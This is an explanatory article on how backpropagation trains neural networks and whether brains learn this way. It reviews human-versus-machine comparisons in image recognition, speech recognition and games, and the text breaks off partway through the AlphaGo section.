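# Why networks trained by backpropagation reached human level at perception and games, and what that says about how brains learn

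## What is a feedforward network, and how does backpropagation train one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another. A training algorithm adjusts the connections between the units little by little until the network performs some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph, choosing a move in Go or predicting the next word of a text. Such networks have matched or passed people on well-known tests of vision, game-playing and language, and nearly all of them learned through one algorithm, backpropagation. Some researchers read this as a hint that brains learn in much the same way, while others regard backpropagation as an engineering method that no brain could run. To judge between these views, one needs to know what the algorithm computes and what information it needs. The explanation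 uses no mathematics beyond the chain rule of elementary calculus.

The smallest part of the network is the unit, or neuron. It receives numbers from other units and multiplies each by the weight of its connection, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. It then adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, puts the total through a fixed function and sends the result onward. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a function whose graph bends, as ReLU's does at zero, units would only multiply and add, and a stack of layers could do nothing that a single layer could not.

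An artificial unit only loosely resembles a living nerve cell. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of network designs and learning rules, describes the biological neuron as a system whose membrane voltage keeps changing under incoming currents and which fires a brief spike when the voltage crosses a threshold. The artificial unit leaves out these dynamics and keeps only a weighted sum and one output number, which can be read roughly as a firing rate.

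*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gave the standard layout for a feedforward network, with input units in the bottom layer, any number of intermediate layers, and output units in the top layer. Connections cannot run within a layer or from a higher layer to a lower one, but they can skip layers on the way up. The units in the intermediate layers are called hidden units. The task determines what the inputs are and what the outputs should be, but not what the hidden units should do.

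### Loss, gradient and credit assignment

Training needs a measure, called the loss, of how wrong the network's output is. A simple version takes the difference between each output and its target, squares it, adds up the squares and halves the sum, so a perfect answer has a loss of zero.

Increasing one weight slightly while holding the others fixed raises or lowers the loss at some rate. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for every weight in the network. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights by small amounts, each in proportion to its rate and in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step reduces the loss more than any other small step of the same length would.

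Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this, but reported that their networks very rarely got stuck at weights much worse than the best ones. They saw this only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few connections fixed the problem, because each one adds a direction in which the weights can move around the barrier that had trapped them.

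Working out how much each weight contributed to a network's success or failure is called the credit assignment problem, and it is hard for weights deep inside the network. Ananthaswamy points out in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway* that backpropagation really assigns blame. The learning machines of the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and Bernard Widrow's ADALINE, avoided this problem because they had only one layer of adjustable weights. Each weight acted directly on an output with a known target, so the error at the output was enough to correct it. The same update rules did not work for networks with more layers, because a hidden unit has no target. Whether it should have been more or less active depends on how the units above it use its signal, and their weights are changing too.

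### The derivation

Backpropagation solves this by starting at the output, where the error is known, and working down. Take one training example, an input with its target. In the forward pass each unit j computes a total zⱼ and an output aⱼ:

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ + bⱼ  and  aⱼ = f(zⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i in the layer below, wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from i to j, bⱼ is the bias and f is the fixed function. The program computes the layers in order from the bottom and must keep the results for the backward pass.

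The central quantity of the backward pass is the error signal of a unit, δⱼ, defined as the rate at which the loss L changes when the total zⱼ changes. For an output unit it follows at once. With the loss L = ½ Σⱼ (aⱼ − tⱼ)², where tⱼ is the target, the derivative of L with respect to the output aⱼ is just aⱼ − tⱼ. The chain rule then multiplies this by the slope f′ of the unit's function:

δⱼ = (aⱼ − tⱼ) · f′(zⱼ)

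A hidden unit takes one more thought. Its output can affect the loss only through the units it feeds. If unit j feeds unit k with weight wₖⱼ, then a small increase in aⱼ raises the total zₖ by wₖⱼ times as much, and the loss responds to zₖ at the rate δₖ. Adding up these effects over all the units that j feeds, and multiplying again by the slope, gives

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

This formula is the backward recursion. It computes each layer's error signals from those of the layer above, down to the first layer.

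What remains is the step from units to weights. The weight wⱼᵢ enters the total zⱼ multiplied by aᵢ, so the gradient for that weight is δⱼ aᵢ, and gradient descent changes it by

Δwⱼᵢ = −η δⱼ aᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, put the formula into words: a weight changes in proportion to how active the sending neuron was and how much of the error the receiving neuron is responsible for. The same error signal serves every weight that leads into a unit, which is why the whole gradient costs about as much to compute as one forward pass.

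Strictly speaking, backpropagation only computes the gradient, and a separate rule determines how to use it to change the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues summed the gradient over all their training examples before changing any weight, and added a fraction of the previous change to each new one. Researchers now typically estimate the gradient from small batches of examples and adjust the step size during training, but they still use the same backward recursion.

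### A worked example

The smallest network that shows the whole procedure has one input x, one hidden unit and one output:

h = ReLU(w₁ · x)  and  y = w₂ · h

Suppose the input and the target are both 1, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4. There are no biases, and the output unit passes on its total unchanged.

The forward pass gives h = 0.5 and y = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The output is 0.8 below the target, so the loss is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32.

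In the backward pass, the error signal at the output is y − 1 = −0.8. The gradient for w₂ is this error times the hidden unit's activity, or −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. The error then passes back over the same connection to the hidden unit and is multiplied by the connection's weight, giving −0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32. The hidden total is positive, so the slope of ReLU is 1 and the hidden unit's error signal stays at −0.32. Multiplying this by the input, 1, gives the gradient for w₁, also −0.32.

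A reader can check this without calculus. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 while keeping w₂ fixed changes the output to 0.204 and the loss to 0.3168. The loss falls by 0.0032, or about 0.32 per unit of increase in w₁.

Both gradients are negative, so both weights should go up. With a learning rate of 0.5, w₁ rises by 0.16 and w₂ by 0.2. The new output is 0.66 × 0.6 = 0.396 and the loss drops to about 0.18. A second round brings it to about 0.05.

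| | w₁ | w₂ | Output y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| After one step | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| After two steps | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

Calculating the update of w₁ required the value of w₂, and much of the later argument about brains depends on this. If w₂ had been −0.4, the input and the hidden activity would have been the same, but the output would have been −0.2, the error −1.2 and the gradient for w₁ +0.48, so w₁ would have had to decrease. You therefore can't tell which way w₁ should change from anything measurable at the first connection, whether the arriving signal or the activity it causes. The size of the change also depends on w₂. In the second step, the gradient for w₁ grows in magnitude to −0.36, although the output error has shrunk, because w₂ has risen from 0.4 to 0.6.

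In a deep network, a weight affects the error through every layer above it. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) describes backpropagation as assigning blame to a neuron by multiplying errors by all the weights downstream of it. This requires a backward path with the same weights as the forward one. The requirement, known as weight transport, became a leading objection to the idea that brains learn by backpropagation.

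### What counts as feedforward

In a feedforward network, signals travel from input to output through successive layers to produce an answer, with no loops within a single pass. A network trained by backpropagation can still be feedforward, because the errors sent backward during training change its weights, not the activities in the pass that produced the answer.

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, are feedforward. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same set of weights to every patch. The derivation still holds, and the gradient for a shared weight is the sum of its contributions at every position. Residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, are also feedforward. Al Mubasher and Awad call both designs and the plain layered network static because the output depends only on the present input.

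The transformer, the design behind current language models, is feedforward within a single pass. Text enters at the bottom, each layer lets positions in the text draw on information from other positions (an operation called attention), and a prediction of the next word, or piece of a word, comes out at the top. No signal returns to a lower layer during the pass. To write a paragraph, however, the program adds the predicted word to the text and runs the network again on the longer input, so the network's output becomes part of its next input. Al Mubasher and Awad therefore place a transformer that is generating text among the sequence models, next to networks with internal loops. This is consistent with calling the transformer feedforward, because that term describes a single pass. When a language model first learns from existing text, its output is not fed back in this way, because the words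 to predict are already there.

Backpropagation can also train recurrent networks, which contain loops. Rumelhart and colleagues showed how to do this by treating each time step as another layer of a feedforward network, storing every unit's activity at every step, and giving all copies of each weight the same average change so that they stay equal.

### Where the algorithm came from

Several people invented backpropagation, mostly without knowing of one another. Control engineers were already computing derivatives backward through the stages of a process in the 1960s. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) treats backpropagation as a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, a general method for differentiating computer programs. It names Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 work as the usual citation for the first published description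 of reverse mode. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), that work was a master's thesis and did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed applying the method to neural networks in 1974 and, according to Schmidhuber, published the first efficient application to them in 1981. Baydin and colleagues report that Werbos's work went unappreciated until David Parker, who had reinvented the method in 1985, came across it, and that Rumelhart's group learned of Parker only after discovering the method themselves.

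Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described backpropagation in a September 1985 technical report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, and then in the short 1986 *Nature* paper that made it famous. Others had invented the method earlier, but the three of them showed that hidden units trained with it learn to represent something useful.

In one of their tests, a network had to decide whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input gives any evidence of symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot do this. A network with just two hidden units learned to do it after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. The weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical pattern cancelled out. Both hidden units then stayed off, which allowed the output unit to switch on. The weights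 on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so two different half-patterns could never cancel.

A second network trained on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, and then got the other four right. Each fact had the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't encode anyone's nationality, generation or branch of the family. Yet after training, one hidden unit separated the English from the Italians, another marked a person's generation, and another marked the branch of the family. These are toy problems, and four held-out facts are a weak test of generalisation.

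### Three claims about how a system learns

People debating whether brains learn as these networks do often conflate three claims of very different strength: that the brain follows gradients, that it does so using error signals specific to each neuron, and that it runs backpropagation.

A system follows gradients if its weight changes, on average, go in a direction that lowers the loss, however it finds that direction. Raman and O’Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, a review of learning in neural circuits, argue that anything that learns must do this, including rules that people describe as gradient-free. For a small change Δw in the weights, the change in the loss is approximately

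ΔL ≈ g · Δw + ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

where g is the gradient and H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves. If the changes are random, they agree with the gradient as often as they oppose it, and the first term averages out to zero. The second term is on average positive in a partly trained network, which means that random tinkering makes matters worse. A rule that brings the loss down in small steps must therefore owe its success to the first term, and that term is negative only when the changes run against the gradient.

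The argument holds if the steps are small and the loss function stays fixed while the system learns. Under those assumptions, the claim that the brain follows gradients means little more than that it improves by small adjustments. For example, one could train the two-weight network above by making small random changes to both weights at once, keeping each change if the loss fell and reversing it if the loss rose. This procedure follows the gradient on average, but it computes no derivatives, and its only feedback is a global score, a single number that is the same for every weight.

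Neuron-specific error signals are a stronger requirement. Raman and O'Leary illustrate this with a tennis coach who marks each serve out of ten. The player could change many things but has only one number as a guide. Separate feedback on the force of the stroke and the position of the head would be far more useful. In the worked example, backpropagation supplied a separate figure for each unit, −0.8 for the output unit and −0.32 for the hidden unit. Neuroscientists call such teaching signals "vectorized", and MIT's account of a recent experiment on mice describes them as personalised instructions to neurons.

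Finding such signals in a brain would not show that the brain runs backpropagation, because other learning methods use them too. The preprint of that experiment, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), lists vectorized teaching signals as a key element of nearly all modern machine learning, and names target propagation and reinforcement learning alongside backpropagation. Target propagation sends desired activities down through the layers instead of errors, and reinforcement learning is learning from reward. The reward is a single number, but the programs that train large game-playing networks convert it into a separate error for each unit before they change any weights.

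A system runs backpropagation itself only if it carries out the backward recursion, using the actual downstream weights and the stored activities of the forward pass. Several procedures don't meet this requirement but still give each neuron its own error. Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights, and their networks still learned. Equilibrium propagation, which Montanari and colleagues derive in their tutorial, has no separate backward pass. The network settles into a steady state, then settles again while a weak force pulls its output towards the target. The difference between the two states gives an estimate of the gradient that becomes exact as the force approaches zero. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, review models in which circuits of neurons approximate backpropagation using simple rules at each synapse.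 If one of those models were right, the brain would be following gradients with neuron-specific errors, but it would not be running the algorithm derived above.

So evidence against backpropagation in the brain does not refute the two weaker claims, and evidence that the brain follows gradients gives little support to the stronger ones. Ananthaswamy's statement that brains are "almost certainly not doing backprop" applies only to the strongest claim. Rumelhart and colleagues already distinguished the claims in their 1986 paper. They end it by calling the procedure, in its current form, "not a plausible model of learning in brains", and in the next sentence recommend looking for more biologically plausible ways of doing gradient descent.

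## Did these networks reach human level at seeing and hearing?

The networks had their first famous success with photographs. From 2010 to 2017, research groups competed each year to build the program that best named objects in pictures from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the groups trained on the same set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every program on the same unseen test images. A program could make five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which none matched the official label.

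In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, entered a deep convolutional network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet challenge. Its error was 16.4%, while the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, gives the 2011 winner's error as 25.8%, so no other team in 2012 did better than the previous year's winner. By 2013 nearly every team used deep convolutional networks.

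| Year | Entry or network | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Winner, without a deep network | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | Six networks combined (Microsoft) | 4.94% |
| February 2015 | Six networks combined (Google) | 4.82% |
| December 2015 | Residual networks | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The organisers had estimated human error at 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first result below that, and *Batch Normalization* (2015) the second. Both papers mainly described engineering fixes that made deep networks easier to train. He, Zhang and colleagues then used connections that skip layers to train networks up to 152 layers deep (*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015), and won that year's contest by combining several of them. The organisers retired the task after 2017.

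### Where the human figure comes from

The 5.1% error rate comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. For each image, this annotator chose five categories from a list of 1,000, with 13 example pictures beside every name. A second annotator practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. If the organisers had used that as the human level, Clarifai's 2013 entry would have beaten it.

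The first annotator's score also depends partly on which images were chosen. With 1,500 images, the 95% range around that score is roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. The two results of February 2015 fall well inside this range, so they effectively tie with the annotator. The residual networks' 3.57% is below it, so they did beat this annotator. The range doesn't account for differences between people, which the second annotator's score suggests are large.

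The annotator's mistakes also had little to do with eyesight. Of 76 errors, the organisers attributed 28 to fine distinctions, mostly between animals (the list has more than 120 breeds of dog). In another 18 cases the annotator did not realise that the right category was on the list, and in 4 there were too few example pictures to show how much a category can vary. So about two thirds of the errors came from not knowing the categories well enough, which more study could have fixed.

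GoogLeNet made 102 errors on the same images, and they differed in kind from the annotator's. The organisers attributed 22 to small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, and 6 to abstract depictions, such as sketches and plush toys. The annotator made no errors of either kind. Another 13 of GoogLeNet's errors were on photographs whose colours or contrast had been changed with a filter, and the annotator made one such error.

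The evidence supports only the claim that, by the end of 2015, networks could sort photographs into these 1,000 categories more accurately than one moderately trained person. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* says that beating that person's result does not make machine vision better than human vision in general, and notes that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

### Better-trained people and corrected labels

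Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a much more thorough comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They objected to allowing five guesses, because a program that recognises a turtle can list all five turtle categories. They also objected to checking a single guess against the official label, because many photographs show several objects and the label names only one. Three of them therefore spent months deciding which labels were acceptable for each of about 40,000 images, and each program or person then got one guess per image.

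Five of the researchers trained on the categories and labelled 2,000 images. Half were from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that some of the same researchers had collected by following the original procedure closely.

| Accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Best network, pretrained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
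| ResNet-50, a standard residual network | 84.2% | 75.7% |

The best network matched the best person on the original images, to within sampling error, but trailed by seven points on the new ones. Every network's score dropped by roughly 5 to 8 points from the original images to the new ones, while no person's dropped by as much as one. Training on a thousand times more data did not close this gap. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both sets, while the best network scored 95% on the original set and 89% on the new one.

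Three of the five had seen the test images while helping to annotate them, which might have raised their scores, although they then avoided the images for six months. The most accurate of the five had not seen them before. A fairer objection is that all five were unusually motivated and had a 400-page labelling guide, and most people would do far worse.

Networks kept improving on this kind of scoring. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 review of the remaining mistakes, reported that the best models scored above 97%, about as high as the best person had. Nearly half of the models' supposed mistakes were acceptable answers, but human reviewers judged 40% to be plainly wrong.

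By then, errors in the labels limited how precisely networks could be compared with people. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) went through all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the part on which researchers usually report results. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. In 2014 the organisers had estimated an error rate of 0.3%. Part of the difference arises because Volkov and colleagues revised the category definitions as they went and checked lookalike species against expert sources. Even so, a difference of a percentage point or two between a network and a person on the old labels means very little.

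### Speech

Claims about hearing rest on word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that a Microsoft system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. The test used calls from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely.

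The system combined convolutional networks with recurrent ones called LSTMs (long short-term memory), and used other recurrent networks to estimate which word sequences were likely. The convolutional networks were the best single models for the sound itself, with the LSTMs close behind. Because the system also relied on recurrent networks, its result is evidence about networks trained by backpropagation more than about feedforward networks.

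To get its human figure, Microsoft slipped the test recordings into the weekly batch it sent to a transcription company, where one person typed and a second corrected. That measures ordinary professional work. IBM's reply, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), tested how well people can do when they take care. Three transcribers each listened to the recordings three or four times, and a senior colleague checked the results.

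| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On CallHome, even IBM's weakest transcriber had an error rate of 8.7% before any checking, well below either machine's. The Switchboard scores also overstate the machines' ability, because 36 of the 40 test speakers appear in the training data. IBM seems right that in 2017 machines were close to human parity on conversations between strangers about a set topic, but far from it on family calls.

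The systems have improved a great deal since. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native British listeners with two systems, including Whisper, a transformer that OpenAI trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio. According to a summary by Aldholmi (2026) in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, the largest version of Whisper beat the listeners in most kinds of noise and tied with them in recorded pub noise.

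Aldholmi's own experiment used Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. In light noise, Whisper got 94% of words right and sighted listeners got 95%. In the heaviest noise, the scores were 55% and 60%, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance. Ten blind listeners got 85% in the heaviest noise, so "human level" depends on which people are tested. The groups were small, listeners could replay each sentence freely, and Whisper had relatively little Arabic in its training data.

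### Altered and unfamiliar images

Backpropagation can be used to fool a network as well as to train it. If the backward pass continues below the first layer of weights, it reaches the pixels and gives a gradient gᵢ for each pixel value. An attacker leaves the weights alone and shifts every pixel value by the same tiny amount ε, upward where gᵢ is positive and downward where it is negative. The loss then rises by approximately

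ΔL ≈ ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

The effects of all the small shifts add up. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, and if the gᵢ are of similar magnitude, the typical effect of random shifts is smaller by a factor of √n, where n is the number of pixel values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values, so the targeted change has nearly 400 times the effect of equally faint random noise. The targeted change produces an adversarial image, which looks unchanged to a person but which the network labels differently.

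Adversarial images show that a network's answer can depend on faint patterns that people ignore. The comparison with people is lopsided, though, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and mount the same attack on it. Engineers can make a network harder to fool by training it on adversarial images with the correct labels, but this usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

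Standard networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture than people do. The ImageNet organisers noticed that the contest's programs were less accurate on objects without surface texture (90.5%) than on objects with a little (94.6%), though people might find plain objects harder too. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combined one object's outline with another's surface, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while the standard networks mostly answered "elephant". Later networks with larger and more varied training sets rely much more on shape.

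The relabelled ImageNet images allow a more recent check. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 images in which the object is a toy, drawing or other imitation, which preserves the real object's outline better than its surface. They also cropped each object to its bounding box, which removes most of the scene around it.

| Accuracy | Images with one category | Of these, toys and drawings | Single objects cut out |
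|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8% | 79.0% | 63.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.5% | 87.3% | 58.0% |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.7% | 85.9% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 74.5% | 72.9% | 59.7% |

EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 are image classifiers trained on labelled categories. SigLIP2-g learned from images paired with text, and Gemma 4 is a language model that accepts images. On toys and drawings, accuracy drops by almost ten points for EfficientNetV2 and about four for EVA-02, so the weakness that the organisers saw in GoogLeNet is smaller but remains. Gemma 4's drop of under two points is within sampling error for so few images, but it is still less accurate on them than any other model in the table.

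Removing the surroundings reduced accuracy more. EVA-02 fell by more than 33 points, from about 91% on whole images to 58%, and ended up slightly behind Gemma 4. Some of the loss occurred because many of the cut-out objects are small. When Volkov and colleagues used wider crops that kept as much background as possible without including another labelled object, EVA-02 still lost 13.6 points. They did not test people on the crops, although people also use context.

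There is less evidence about unusual views. The organisers found that their annotator coped better than GoogLeNet with rotated images and extreme close-ups, but gave no count. Researchers later built test sets of unusual views, among them ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions. Some of the low scores on these sets are due to wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 436 of ObjectNet's 18,574 images are mislabelled, along with 433 of the 7,500 in ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. They based the estimate on images where two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label, and assumed that the models are about as reliable on those sets as on ImageNet. Wrong labels can't explain the loss that Shankar and colleagues measured on new images, because they had checked the labels by hand.

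### Multimodal models in 2026

Most people now encounter machine vision through multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. On the corrected ImageNet labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 77.6%, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 77.0% and Google's Gemma 4 74.9%, while EVA-02, which had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories from labelled examples, scored 91.4%. Knowing those categories still raises a model's score, so the gap doesn't show that the general models see worse.

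In other respects the general models now match or outperform people. In 2014, people were better than GoogLeNet at reading words in pictures. On images where the object can only be identified by reading text, GPT-5.4 scored 87.3%, nine points above its average on single-category images, while EfficientNetV2 scored nearly seven points below its own average. Volkov and colleagues also describe a trial in which trained annotators rechecked difficult images where their labels differed from those of GPT-4o, an older model. In about half the cases, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

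Models' basic perception has lagged behind their expert knowledge. *BabyVision* (2026) cites Gemini 3 Pro's score of 92.8% on MMMU, a test of expert-level questions about images. A high MMMU score is weaker evidence of good vision than it seems, because an earlier model scored 42.9% without being shown the images. On BLINK, a 2024 set of visual problems that need no special knowledge, people scored 95.7% and the leading models of the time scored far lower. *BabyVision* tests abilities that children have before they can speak, and compares models with children aged 3 to 12.

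*KidVis* (2026) tested 20 models on tasks such as visual tracking, without training them on the tasks first. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100, which serves as the human baseline. Three children are enough to show that the tasks are easy for a child, but too few to tell whether a model that scores 93 is behind children in general. Both tests date from January 2026, so their results do not cover models released since then.

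### Equal scores and different errors

Two observers with the same score may still fail on different images. A standard way to check is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share one would expect if their errors fell independently. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

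The organisers' 2014 counts are detailed enough to work this out. The first annotator and GoogLeNet both succeeded on 1,352 of the 1,500 images and both failed on 30. Only the annotator succeeded on 72, and only GoogLeNet on 46. These counts give a κ of about 0.30, compared with about 0.25 for the second annotator and GoogLeNet, and about 0.23 for the two annotators on the 204 images they both labelled.

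GoogLeNet's errors overlapped with each person's about as much as the two people's errors overlapped with each other. These figures are rough, because the samples are small and the second annotator missed many images by overlooking the right category. They suggest that a low overlap between a person and a network is weak evidence that the network sees differently from people, unless we also know how much people differ. The kinds of error are better evidence, since people mixed up dog breeds while GoogLeNet missed the ant on the stem.

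A network can also score well for reasons that have little to do with seeing. EVA-02 matched the original ImageNet label on about 43,940 of the images that show at least one of the categories. At most 42,570 of those matches can be correct answers on properly labelled images. In at least 1,370 cases, therefore, it gave the same wrong answer as the label, which is a third of the 4,150 images whose label names the wrong category. Some of these must be lookalike animals that would confuse anyone, but EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet's labels and had probably learned the labellers' habits too. On the 4,150 mislabelled images, EVA-02 gave a correct answer 34% of the time and GPT-5.4 44%, although EVA-02 was almost 14 points ahead overall.

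Speech recognition shows the same pattern. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* tested four systems on the speech of non-native speakers and found Whisper at least as accurate as human listeners. But its errors were quite unlike theirs, especially in heavy noise. According to a University of Zurich news release on the experiment, by Patman and Chodroff, listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down the fragment they had caught, while Whisper was more likely to produce a complete, grammatical sentence, filling the gaps with something the speaker had never said.

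## How did they come to beat people at games?

Every photograph in ImageNet has a label, so the error at the network's output is easy to compute. A game of Go can run past 200 moves, and the only feedback is who won, even though the winner may have made bad moves and the loser good ones. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls the difficulty of working out which of many actions led to the final reward the temporal credit assignment problem. Backpropagation can't solve it alone, because the backward pass has to start from a target for the output. Game-playing systems therefore needed a way to turn results into targets. Most of them also searched ahead through possible moves, so their wins were not due to the network alone.

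### Backgammon: the next prediction as target

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. It used a plain layered network that took in a backgammon position and estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a double-stakes win. To choose a move, the program ran the network on every position it could reach with the current dice roll and picked the one with the best expected result. It trained by playing both sides of each game, starting from random weights.

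The training method uses each prediction as the target for the one before it. Suppose the network puts White's chance of winning at 0.60, and at 0.70 one move later. The later estimate rests on one more roll of the dice and is probably better, so the program treats 0.70 as the correct answer for the earlier position. After the last move, the actual result takes the place of the next prediction. For a single output Y, the weights w change by

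Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where the sum runs over all positions k up to the present one, α is the learning rate and ∇Yₖ is the gradient of the prediction at position k, which backpropagation can supply. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far a new error also corrects older predictions. With λ = 0, only the latest prediction changes, and news of a win spreads backward one position at a time over many games. With λ = 1 and small steps, the successive differences add up, and the total correction for each position depends on the gap between its prediction and the final result.

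A network with 40 hidden units, given only the raw position, learned in 200,000 games to play as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-designed features. TD-Gammon 1.0 added those features and lost by 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Later versions added a short search, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. Forty games of backgammon are too few to show which of two players that close is better. The program also changed how experts play. They had favoured one way of playing certain opening rolls for 30 years, and nearly all of them dropped it after TD-Gammon rated it lower than an alternative.

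Tesauro credited part of the program's success to the dice, which forced it into varied positions and helped ensure that even random play eventually finished a game and produced a result to learn from. Chess and Go lack both advantages.

### Atari: learning from the screen

DQN (deep Q-network), from the London company DeepMind, received only the pixels and score of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Its convolutional network took in the last four frames and estimated how many points would follow each joystick action. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate, without searching through possible future moves, and during training it sometimes took a random action.

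The target again combines what has just happened with a later prediction:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next screen, and the maximum is the network's highest estimate over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, set to 0.99, makes later points count slightly less. The output for the action taken gets the error Q(s, a) − y, and every other output gets zero, because there is no evidence of what those actions would have earned. To stabilise training, DeepMind's researchers computed targets with an older copy of the network, so that the targets did not shift at every update, and trained on random samples of stored play, because successive frames are nearly identical.

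In 2015 they reported results on 49 games, with this score for each:

100 × (DQN's score − random play) / (tester's score − random play)

The tester was a professional who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each. DeepMind counted a score of 75 or more as comparable to a human's, so "human level" included scores below the tester's. DQN reached that level on 29 of the 49 games. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before earning any points.

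*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that DQN used the same design and training procedure for all 49 games, but a network trained on one game could not play another well. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, questioned how much depth contributed to DQN's results. They built some of the assumptions in DQN's network into a fixed set of features, gave these to a linear learner with no hidden layers, and got results competitive with DQN's. Networks trained later with evolution strategies, which don't use backpropagation, also played many of the same games well.

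### Go: results and search as labels

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo's two networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, and the value network estimated who would win from a position.

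The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves, which is a labelling task like ImageNet with the expert's move as the correct category. It then improved by playing. Let z be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and let pₐ be the probability that the network gave to move a. The error at the output for that move is

δₐ = z (pₐ − yₐ)

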